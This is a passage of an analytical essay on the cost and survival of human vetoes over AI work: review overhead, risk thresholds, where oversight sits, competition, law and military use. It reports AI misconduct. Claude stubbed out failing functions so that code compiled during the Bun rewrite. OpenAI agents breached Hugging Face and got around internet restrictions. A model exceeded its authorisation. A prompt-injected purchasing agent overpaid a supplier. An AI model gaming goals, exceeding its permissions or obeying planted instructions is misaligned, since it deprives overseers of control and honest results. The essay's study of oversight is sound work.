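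Most of the overhead comes from preparing for the audit, so examining only a sample may not keep it as modest as Bodkin and colleagues expect. Staff won't know which piece of work the auditors will choose, so they have to understand all of it. That takes time they could have saved by leaving the work to the AI.

### Why the same review costs more as AI gets faster

Suppose, as an illustration, that a job took a person 8 hours. An AI does it in 0.1 hour, and a human review takes 0.5 hour. If people review a share *q* of the jobs, then

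speed-up = 8/(0.1 + 0.5q)

The work gets done 80 times faster without review, about 13 times faster if people review every job, and 64 times faster if they review 5 percent of jobs. In the table, the AI's speed varies while the review time stays at half an hour.

| Time the AI needs | Speed-up without review | Speed-up if people review every job | Speed-up if they review 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
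| 1 hour | 8 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 hour | 80 | 13 | 64 |
| 0.01 hour | 800 | 16 | 229 |

Reviewing every job takes away 11 percent of the speed-up when the AI needs four hours and 98 percent when it needs 36 seconds. The review takes half an hour in both cases, so each time an organisation buys a faster model, the veto takes up a larger share of the total time. With full review, a job that takes eight hours without AI can never be sped up more than 16 times (8/0.5), however fast the AI becomes. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation can't save more time than that part takes.

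An AI can start the next job while the last one waits for approval, so the wait doesn't have to reduce total output if the jobs are independent and there are enough reviewers. In an eight-hour day, an AI that needs 0.1 hour per job finishes 80 jobs, and a reviewer can check 16. Reviewing every job takes five reviewers for each running copy of the AI, while reviewing 5 percent of them takes one person two hours a day.

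Hiring more reviewers doesn't speed up the work when each step depends on the one before. Ten such steps would take the AI one hour alone, but six hours if a person had to approve each one. Much research is like this, because the result of one experiment determines the next.

### Which cases are worth reviewing

If people can't review everything, they need a rule for choosing. Let *p* be the chance that a plan is harmful, H the size of the harm, B the benefit of a good plan and R the cost of a review. Let *d* be the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful plan and *f* the chance that she refuses a good one. Review is worthwhile when the harm she can expect to prevent exceeds the cost of her time plus the expected loss from false vetoes:

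p × d × H > R + (1 − p) × f × B

Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which a plan is worth reviewing:

p > (R + fB)/(dH + fB)

Suppose a review costs $20, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of harmful plans and refuses 2 percent of good ones. Suppose also that a good plan is worth $500 and a harmful one does $50,000 of damage. Review then pays if the chance that a plan is harmful is above 30/30,010, or about 1 in 1,000.

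| Assumption changed | Review pays above a chance of about |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reviewer catches only 14% of harmful plans | 1 in 230 |
| Harm is $5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| A good plan is worth $50,000 | 1 in 30 |

The 14 percent is roughly the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. If reviewers refuse so few, a veto justifies its expense in far fewer cases. The last row shows why people might drop the veto over very valuable plans first. A 2 percent chance of losing a $50,000 benefit is expensive, and the veto may not be worth it unless the possible harm grows with the benefit.

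Someone has to choose the $50,000 figure for the harm, because nobody can look up what it costs to leave a valley without an ambulance. That choice is a value judgment, so it belongs to whoever has value authority over the question. People can also decline to set a price. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) treats some actions as requiring human review whatever it costs, such as decisions with legal effects on a person, which European data protection law restricts machines from making alone.

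The rule also depends on a reliable estimate of the chance of harm. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 plans, 20 of them harmful, and a filter flags 500 plans for review. The costs and the reviewers' error rates are the same as before.

| Plans that people review | Harmful plans they stop, on average | Harm prevented minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 12 | $300,000 |
| 500 flagged plans, including 18 of the harmful ones | 10.8 | $525,000 |
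| 500 flagged plans, including 4 of the harmful ones | 2.4 | $105,000 |

A good filter is better than reviewing every plan, because it saves $190,000 of reviewers' time and avoids about 190 false vetoes. A bad filter is much worse than reviewing every plan, but the organisation might not notice. With either filter, its staff review 500 plans and refuse a few, and the harm they miss is in plans that nobody has read.

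The AI that proposes the plans may be best placed to estimate their risk. But if its goals differ from people's, it has a reason to understate the risk, and if it has misunderstood their values, it may do so without meaning to. A separate AI can help if it doesn't have the same blind spots. Past records are useful for common harms, but estimating the rate of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 cases takes thousands of cases, and a new kind of plan has no record.

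People can also decide in advance that certain kinds of plan always need review. The county could require review for any plan that lengthens anyone's wait by more than five minutes. Such categories include some harmless plans and miss harms that nobody thought of, but the people who set the categories don't have to predict how likely harm is.

People can check the estimate, whoever supplies it, by reviewing a random sample of the plans the filter let through. If reviewers never missed a harmful plan, about 3,000 reviews that found none would support 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged plans were harmful. If reviewers catch only 60 percent of harmful plans, they need about 5,000 such reviews, which cost $100,000. That expense is large for a system that makes 10,000 plans but very small for one that makes ten million.

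So far each plan has stood alone, but an AI that makes a mistake once may repeat it. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an invented purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's prices. It overpays by 20 percent, and does so 40 times before the monthly review. To include such repetition, they write the expected cost per action as

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

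where *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread and the harm is smaller than the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is to review nothing. If β is 1.5, it is cheapest to review about 22 percent of actions when *h* is 30 percent of *c*, and about 92 percent when *h* is 80 percent of *c*.

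Darapaneni and colleagues point out that nobody has measured these quantities in practice, so a company can't use their formula to decide how much to review. The formula does show why reviewing some cheap, low-risk actions can make sense even when no single action would justify a review.

### Where to put the veto

The time a veto takes also depends on what people have to approve. Suppose the county's AI makes 50,000 ambulance moves a year under 52 weekly plans, all serving one goal. The hours in the table are invented, but they differ mainly because the number of items to review differs.

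| Veto over | Human time per year | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move | 1,667 hours, at 2 minutes each | A harmful move before it happens | Patterns that appear only across many moves |
| Each weekly plan | 156 hours, at 3 hours each | A harmful pattern, such as leaving the valley exposed | Departures from the plan and effects that it doesn't mention |
| Flagged exceptions | 125 hours, for 1% of moves at 15 minutes each | Unusual moves of a kind that someone foresaw | Anything the filter doesn't flag |
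| Goals and limits | 40 hours | An unacceptable aim, or a result outside a limit | Harm within the limits, in how the AI pursues the goal |
| Reversal afterwards | Little until something goes wrong, then the cost of undoing it | The continuation of a harm that people have noticed | Harm already done and harm that nobody notices |

A veto over goals and limits averages about three seconds of human time per move. If a faster AI made five million moves a year, reviewing every move would take 100 times as many hours, while reviewing the goals and limits would still take 40. Judging a goal also requires the least skill and leaves time for a public hearing. Goals and limits are therefore an attractive place for a value veto once AI works much faster than people.

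The weakness of a veto over goals is that an AI can pursue an acceptable goal through unacceptable actions. For example, it might cut the average response time by moving the valley's ambulance. If the county added a 20-minute limit for every district, the AI could no longer make the valley wait 25 minutes. But it might meet the limit by sending a paramedic on a motorcycle to patients who need a ride to hospital. English ambulance services sometimes did this to meet an eight-minute target before the rules changed in 2017.

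The goal can also get distorted as it passes from one AI agent to another. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each agent loses 3 percent of what people intended, a chain of five loses about 14 percent and a chain of ten about 26 percent. The 3 percent is an assumption, but the calculation illustrates how approving the goal at the top of a chain can give people little control over the actions at the bottom.

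Nobody can list every necessary limit in advance. The county would probably not learn that it needed a rule about motorcycles until someone looked at individual calls. Reviewing some plans and actions is therefore useful for finding missing limits, even where the main veto is over goals.

People can also have software enforce the limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes specifying what a system of agents may do in a document separate from the agents. Other software would block anything outside that specification, so that safety wouldn't depend on the agents' self-restraint, and would pause at set checkpoints for a person's permission. This adds almost no human work per action, but it covers only limits whose breach a program can recognise. Software can easily block an agent from deleting patient records, for example, but it can't enforce a rule against treating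 the valley unfairly until someone has spelled out what counts as unfair.

The power to reverse a decision doesn't slow the AI down, and it has few drawbacks as long as the decisions are good. But restoring the valley's ambulance won't help someone who died waiting for it. Reversal also requires people to keep the old arrangement available. If the county sells the valley's ambulance station, the new arrangement becomes the default and going back becomes much more expensive. In AI research, Bodkin and colleagues warn that fixing a flaw in a trained model may require retraining the model, if anyone can detect the flaw at all. Trying a plan in one district for a week limits the damage but causes some delay.

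AI companies are already moving their vetoes away from individual actions. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who places Anthropic at step 3 of his AI adoption scale and "pushing toward 4". At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, while people set the intent and handle exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues object that neither step includes a check on whether people understand the work.

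### What happened to review when output doubled

The best measurements of this change come from software, where companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what. A programmer usually submits code as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the product. Each pull request is a small proposal, so rejecting one is close to vetoing a plan.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise may have had other causes, and the researchers' main estimate is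 that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written human comments | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and doubled the number she approved without commenting.

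The figures imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The company didn't reduce the total amount of careful review, but nearly all of the extra output received none.

Delay followed the pattern expected of a queue. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first piece of work to the final decision. That figure then fell because more changes were bypassing human review. For changes that a person had commented on, the figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to the decision, after adjusting for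 size and author.

Less human review did not produce an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to make repairs than to add new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but they note that these measures miss security holes, failures in use and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company had unusually generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains.

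The study shows how one organisation responded when review became the bottleneck, but it doesn't measure how many harmful changes the missing reviews would have stopped. Comments also don't measure attention very well, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, but the study doesn't separate the pull requests that were refused from those that their authors abandoned. The data also don't distinguish objections about values from objections about bugs.

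*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that open-source projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, even though pull requests from four out of five agents drew more comments. It suggests that the agents' changes may be narrower and so easier to assess. *On Autopilot?* (2026), also a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests made by a human and an AI together were closed without any explicit review. In these studies too, a quick decision could mean that the change was easy to assess or that the reviewer was careless.

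### One engineer and a million lines of code

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project where reading everything was not feasible. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and wrote the first version in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that prevents many kinds of memory error. The translation took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with up to four workflows and 64 copies of Claude running at once. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is describing his employer's product.

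The translation added about a million lines. At ten lines a minute, one person would need more than 40 working weeks to read them. Instead, for each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The two reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks, then tested whether the new program behaved as it should.

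Sumner instead spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. He read the workflows' output to look for problems, and when he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced it and left the repairs to Claude. He also compared much of the new code with the old. He merged the translation once the tests had passed on every platform, but did not yet release it as a finished version.

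He also chose a translation that was easy to check instead of one that was better Rust. The new code matches the Zig version almost line by line, so anyone who knew the old code can follow it, and the team is putting off improvements until after the release. Choosing an explainable plan meant that the code will need more work later.

The project also shows how a machine can meet an approved goal in an unwanted way. Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile into something the computer could run. Claude took this as permission to replace the functions that failed with empty stand-ins, which would compile but not do their job. A veto over goals would not have stopped this, because Sumner had set the goal himself. He noticed the problem in the output and told the AI reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to excuse it. The problem stopped within hours.

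Some of Bun's tests use so much memory or start so many processes that they can disable a computer. Sumner writes that instructions were not enough to contain them, so he had the operating system enforce limits on memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a step written inside a safety check ran in the old version, but Rust removes such checks from the finished product, so the step disappeared too. The AI reviewers, the tests and Sumner all missed it. Anthropic has used the Rust version in Claude Code since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude program on his computer.

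So one engineer could supervise far more work than he could read, but the conditions were unusually good. He knew the old program better than almost anyone, the tests already existed, and he could compare every line with a version that worked. The county has no earlier program that defines the right answer for its ambulances. The rewrite also barely changed what Bun does for its users, so Sumner never had to refuse code that worked.

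## How small the cost must be to survive competition

Refusing something that works means giving up a benefit that a less scrupulous rival can take. The county can accept losing 20 seconds per ambulance call because no other county is competing for its patients. A company or an army that keeps a veto that puts it at a disadvantage may lose ground to a rival without one, and how much it loses depends largely on whether the disadvantage compounds.

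### Level costs and growth costs

A *level cost* lowers output once by a fixed share. If review takes a tenth of a company's capacity, output is 10 percent lower than it would otherwise be, both this year and in ten years. A *growth cost* lowers the rate of growth, so the loss of output gets larger every year. Review creates a growth cost when it slows work that later work builds on, as in research, or reduces profits that the company would have reinvested.

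Suppose two equal rivals grow continuously at a rate *g*, and one of them keeps a veto that lowers its growth by *c*. After *t* years their sizes are e^(gt) and e^((g − c)t), so

veto keeper's share of the combined total = 1/(1 + e^(ct))

The common growth rate drops out, and only the difference matters.

| What the veto costs | Keeper's share after 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of output, once | 47.4% | 47.4% |
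| 1 percentage point of growth a year | 47.5% | 37.8% |
| 5 points a year | 37.8% | 7.6% |
| 50 points a year | 0.7% | practically nothing |

Turning the formula round shows how small the cost must be. To hold at least a share *s* after T years, the keeper needs

c ≤ ln((1 − s)/s)/T

A company that wants 40 percent of the total after 20 years can give up about 2 points of growth a year. If it will accept 25 percent, it can give up about 5.5 points.

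A business can lose 50 points of growth only where growth is very fast, since one growing at 3 percent a year would have to shrink drastically to lose that much. But a given veto also takes away more points when growth is fast. If review reduces the growth rate by a tenth, the keeper grows 0.3 points a year slower when rivals grow at 3 percent, and still has 49 percent of the total after ten years. When rivals grow at 100 percent a year, the same tenth is 10 points, and the keeper is left with 27 percent.

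The keeper in that last case would also be about 8,000 times its original size. A firm with loyal customers can survive for decades on a small share. Share matters most where strength is relative, as in war, or where the larger rival can buy up the chips, staff and electricity that both need.

The example assumes that growth continues, no regulation applies, and neither side suffers a catastrophic loss. If there is a limit to how good the product can get, the keeper reaches it later and catches up, so its slower growth only causes a delay. But if the first to arrive takes the whole market, as with a patent, even a short delay can lose it. A regulation that imposes the same veto on both rivals makes *c* zero, even if the veto itself is expensive.

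Catastrophic losses can reverse the result. Suppose the veto lowers a firm's annual growth by 1 percentage point, but a rival without it has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that halves its size. Those accidents lower the rival's growth by an average of 0.02 × ln 2, or about 1.4 points, so the firm with the veto does better in the long run. Yet the rival has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without an accident, and it grows faster until one happens. With five such rivals whose risks are independent, at least one will almost certainly avoid an accident for ten years and outgrow the firm with the veto. Investors who look only at the winner may conclude that the veto was a waste.

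### The alignment tax and the race to be first

AI researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the extra cost of building a system aligned with human wishes instead of the cheapest alternative. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who popularised the term, distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and finding methods that lower it.

The tax can be negative when training a model on people's preferences makes it more useful to them. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this training made a model worse at some standard tests, but that mixing in some of the original training data removed most of the loss. People also preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that lacked this training. Companies didn't need a law to make them adopt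 a method like that. But such training is done once per model, whereas a human veto takes someone's time on every decision it covers and sometimes blocks what the customer asked for.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the tax is positive and the first team to finish wins. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its *s* is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

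Take two teams that know each other's capability, with one ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore takes the gamble if s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader can afford a safety level of at most

s = Δ/e

or 1, if that is lower. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, so that a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead supports a safety level of 0.5, and at 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

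Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, more information can too, because teams that know exactly how far they can cut safety and still win are less cautious than teams that don't know where they stand. The model covers a single race with a single prize, in which safety always slows a team down. Companies that sell to the same customers every month have more to lose from an unsafe product than the teams in the model do, but they have less to gain from patience if they believe the race will end with one winner.

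### Institutions that no longer need people

The rules of competition are fixed in both models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI would change who has the power to set them. In its account, economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work and thought. A government that let its people starve would soon lose its tax revenue and its army. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

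If AI does the work better, that dependence weakens. Workers achieve nothing by striking if their employer doesn't need them. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI, and they expect the winners to use their money to influence the law. Firms and workers would also stop investing in human skills once they expected AI to replace those skills, which would speed up the change.

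This means that a value veto becomes harder to keep in two ways once the humans holding it no longer add skill. Each review becomes a pure expense, and its supporters lose the bargaining power that might have made someone pay for it. The veto holders who kept their power over generals and managers could withhold other things, such as budgets and capital. Workers and taxpayers can withhold their work and taxes, but this gives them power only as long as someone needs what they provide.

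Mckernon and Shovelain argue in *Keep humans in the loop* that staff who deal with other people limit how far competition can push an organisation, because they can object when something is about to hurt people. An army of robots is less constrained by what its members are willing to do. Mckernon and Shovelain suggest automating solitary work such as data entry before jobs that connect many people. They also prefer remote-controlled drones to fully autonomous ones, though they dislike both.

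One reply to this argument is that pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments take great care not to offend them because they vote and own property. People who stopped working could likewise keep their votes and shares. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through ownership or redistribution, but think their influence over economic decisions would still shrink. Pensioners also live in societies where most other adults work and expect to grow old themselves, which makes their example less reassuring.

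Norway is a better example because its government gets a large income from oil, which doesn't depend on its citizens' work, yet remains accountable to them. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, while several other oil states never became democracies. This suggests that a veto has a better chance of surviving if people establish it while they still have leverage. But Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and engineers, so its example doesn't show that a veto would survive when citizens are needed for almost nothing.

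A more technical reply is that if AI systems are aligned, everyone will have a capable assistant to look after their interests. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. An AI that faithfully served a company could still correctly advise the company that its veto was losing it business. Assistants might help people negotiate a rule that binds every company, but someone would still have to enforce it.

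### Laws that make rivals pay too

The simplest way to protect a costly human veto is to require it of every competitor. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a foreign company can't undercut a European rival there by leaving the human out, though it still can elsewhere.

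The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. The delay affects companies unequally, because one that built in the oversight by the original date bears the cost for another 16 months while its rivals can wait.

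California's ban on AI-only firing decisions, adopted in 2026, preserves a human's power to block a firing at little cost to employers. If a manager on $80 an hour spends half an hour on a case, the review costs $40, while employing the worker costs tens of thousands of dollars a year. That is too little to make an employer leave the state. But the governor vetoed a bill with a similar ban in October 2025, so a low cost per decision doesn't guarantee political support.

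Laws of this kind set the same minimum for all rivals, and competition then pushes each of them towards it. An employer that has to involve a human will tend to choose the cheapest involvement the law accepts. A manager who signs a list of 50 names in ten minutes costs far less than one who spends half an hour on each name, and is much less likely to refuse anything. To make rivals pay for a real veto, a law would have to require human reviewers and also test them, for instance with planted cases.

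Governments also allow exceptions to their own rules where they face no competitor. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reported in October 2026 that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and governmentwide policy. The officer has to document the reasons. Nobody else makes arrests at the border, so the pressure to drop the human there comes from workload and budgets, which a law against competitors wouldn't relieve.

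The rivals could also reach an agreement among themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

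The companies first promised measures that each could take alone without losing much speed. Before slowing down, each company would want proof that the others were slowing too. The embedded evaluators could help provide that proof, so the first promises may be a step towards an agreement to slow down. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and President Trump said the same week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

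### Who will pay for a veto

A veto can also last if someone pays extra for it. Customers have good reason to pay when the veto protects them. Patients may prefer a hospital where they can refuse the recommended treatment, and a company may pay for an AI agent that waits for approval before deleting files. Customers have much less reason to pay for a veto that protects someone else. A bank's customers gain nothing when a reviewer stops the bank from unfairly rejecting other applicants.

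On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI to the military, a very large customer, must accept "any lawful use" of their models, which meant giving up their veto over particular lawful uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes how Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

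In June the government turned its position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, unless they grant a temporary waiver. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "steerable, and controllable". The government is willing to accept the burden of keeping its own veto over these systems, but not of giving its suppliers one. It has a serious argument for this, since officials who answer to elected leaders have a better claim than a software company to decide how a country fights.

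Explaining why Anthropic refused autonomous weapons, Amodei said that they might prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. If reliability is the whole objection, a more reliable model would remove it. A supplier that objected to machines deciding whom to kill would have to keep refusing, and keep losing contracts, however accurate its models became.

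Insurers could pay for a human veto by charging less to companies that keep one. They would gain if the veto reduced claims by more than the discount. But insurers need data on past losses to calculate a discount, and AI has too short a record. Some have chosen to avoid the risk instead. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes these claims has no reason to check how a company oversees its AI. The company then bears the loss itself, which gives it a stronger reason to keep a veto if it expects to be caught and made to pay.

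### Losses that a veto prevents

A failure of control can delay an AI company's work, as OpenAI found in 2026. In July, a swarm of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and using its most capable models with tools.

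If a company's capability doubles every four months, roughly the pace Anthropic has estimated for the length of the tasks AI can complete, a single two-week pause leaves it about 8 percent behind a rival that didn't stop, and the gap stays at 8 percent. Repeated pauses widen the gap because they slow the company's growth. A company that stopped for two weeks in every two months would lose almost a quarter of its growth, and after a year a rival that had kept going would be about 1.6 times as capable.

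Some of OpenAI's rivals had also slowed down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its own models breached outside organisations during tests. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. The companies hadn't agreed to stop together, but similar accidents gave them similar reasons to delay, so each lost less ground to its competitors than it would have by delaying alone.

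In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The decision is better evidence than the pauses are that a company will hold back a valuable product before it does any harm outside the company. But customers, like the public, don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. A harder test would be whether a company would hold back a model that did exactly what its buyers wanted but was unacceptable to everyone else.

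A veto pays for itself only if whoever keeps it would bear the loss it prevents. In the earlier example, the accident halved the size of the company that caused it. If the same accident cost the company only 5 percent of its size and strangers bore the rest of the loss, it would lower the company's growth by only about 0.1 points a year, and a veto costing 1 point would not be worth keeping. Liability law can shift the loss back to the company, but only until the company goes bankrupt. If a disaster would cause losses greater than the company's whole value, even full liability gives the company too little reason to be careful.

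### Spending a lead

A company that is ahead can afford to lose some ground. In the growth example, a keeper that starts out *k* times as large as its rival stays ahead for

ln(k)/c years

If a group that keeps a human veto starts out twice as large as a rival without one, and the veto lowers its annual growth by 5 percentage points, the rival catches up in about 14 years. If the veto lowers growth by 50 points, the rival catches up in about 17 months.

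Anthropic made this reasoning explicit in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments. The earlier version included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race model predicts such a condition, because the leader's safety level in the model depends on the size of its lead. The commitment is therefore weakest when the race is closest, which is also when every other company is under the most pressure to cut corners on safety.

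One can defend the change. If a careful company pauses and a careless one takes its place, the outcome may be worse, and a promise that nobody expects the company to keep protects no one. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, and if all of them do, none will pause. Anthropic did stop some of its training that summer. It may have judged that it could tolerate the delay, or that continuing was riskier than falling behind.

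A lead is also a poor basis for a permanent veto, because it runs out. It can give the leader enough time to test for a few months or to negotiate a common rule. If the leader uses up its lead without getting such a rule, it is level with its rivals and has to choose again between keeping the veto and keeping pace with them.

### War at machine speed

In war, a side that falls behind may not get the chance to catch up, and no court can make the enemy keep humans in its systems too. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that if a person makes the decision, the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting runs at human speed, while an enemy that leaves the decision to machines could be many times faster. Human review can then be a structural disadvantage as well as a safeguard.

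The article's best figures are about hacking. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. When defenders have a day, a half-hour review of a proposed repair takes about 2 percent of it. If the average fell to an hour, which the tracker's keepers projected for later in 2026, the same review would take half. At one minute, which they projected for 2028, the review would be impossible. Defenders can usually undo a bad repair, so they could let the AI act and keep the power to reverse its repairs.

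A lethal strike is irreversible, but few lethal decisions are as urgent as a repair during an attack. Defenders have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and Deveraux treats this as a generally accepted use of automation. Planning a strike on a fuel depot can take days, and a commander who spends ten minutes judging the risk to civilians loses little. The Cipher Brief article limits its argument to a specific class of decisions and says people add real value in planning, intelligence and logistics. The speed argument therefore supports removing the human from some engagements, but people can easily stretch it to cover decisions that could wait.

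An army that hurries its human reviewers still accepts the delay of review but gets little of the protection. The article cites press reports that Israeli officers in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, approved targets from an AI system called Lavender that they had no time to verify.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former Army Ranger officer Ramos (2026) argues for keeping people in close ground combat. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire on the wrong location after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that machines can't judge intent in a street full of rubble and civilians, though they may suit the open ocean or the upper air. His argument is mostly about competence. He says the limitation is structural, not a matter of data or computing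 power. If he is wrong, the only reason left to keep a human would be that a person can take responsibility, as Ramos did at once by radio.

American policy allows both views. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires the designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes an official explanation that "appropriate" is a flexible term. Deveraux would make it more specific by certifying the people who plan such missions, setting out what a commander must do before launching a weapon, restricting targets and situations, and investigating mistakes. Under his scheme, proper planning by trained staff would count as the required judgment. Any human refusal would come before the launch, so it wouldn't slow the weapon in combat,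 but nobody could respond if a child walked into the target area afterwards.

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. Annual review makes sense for rules that exist because machines make mistakes, since those mistakes change with each new model. But a rule that exists because people should decide whom to kill has no reason to change with the models, and each review gives its opponents another chance to weaken it.

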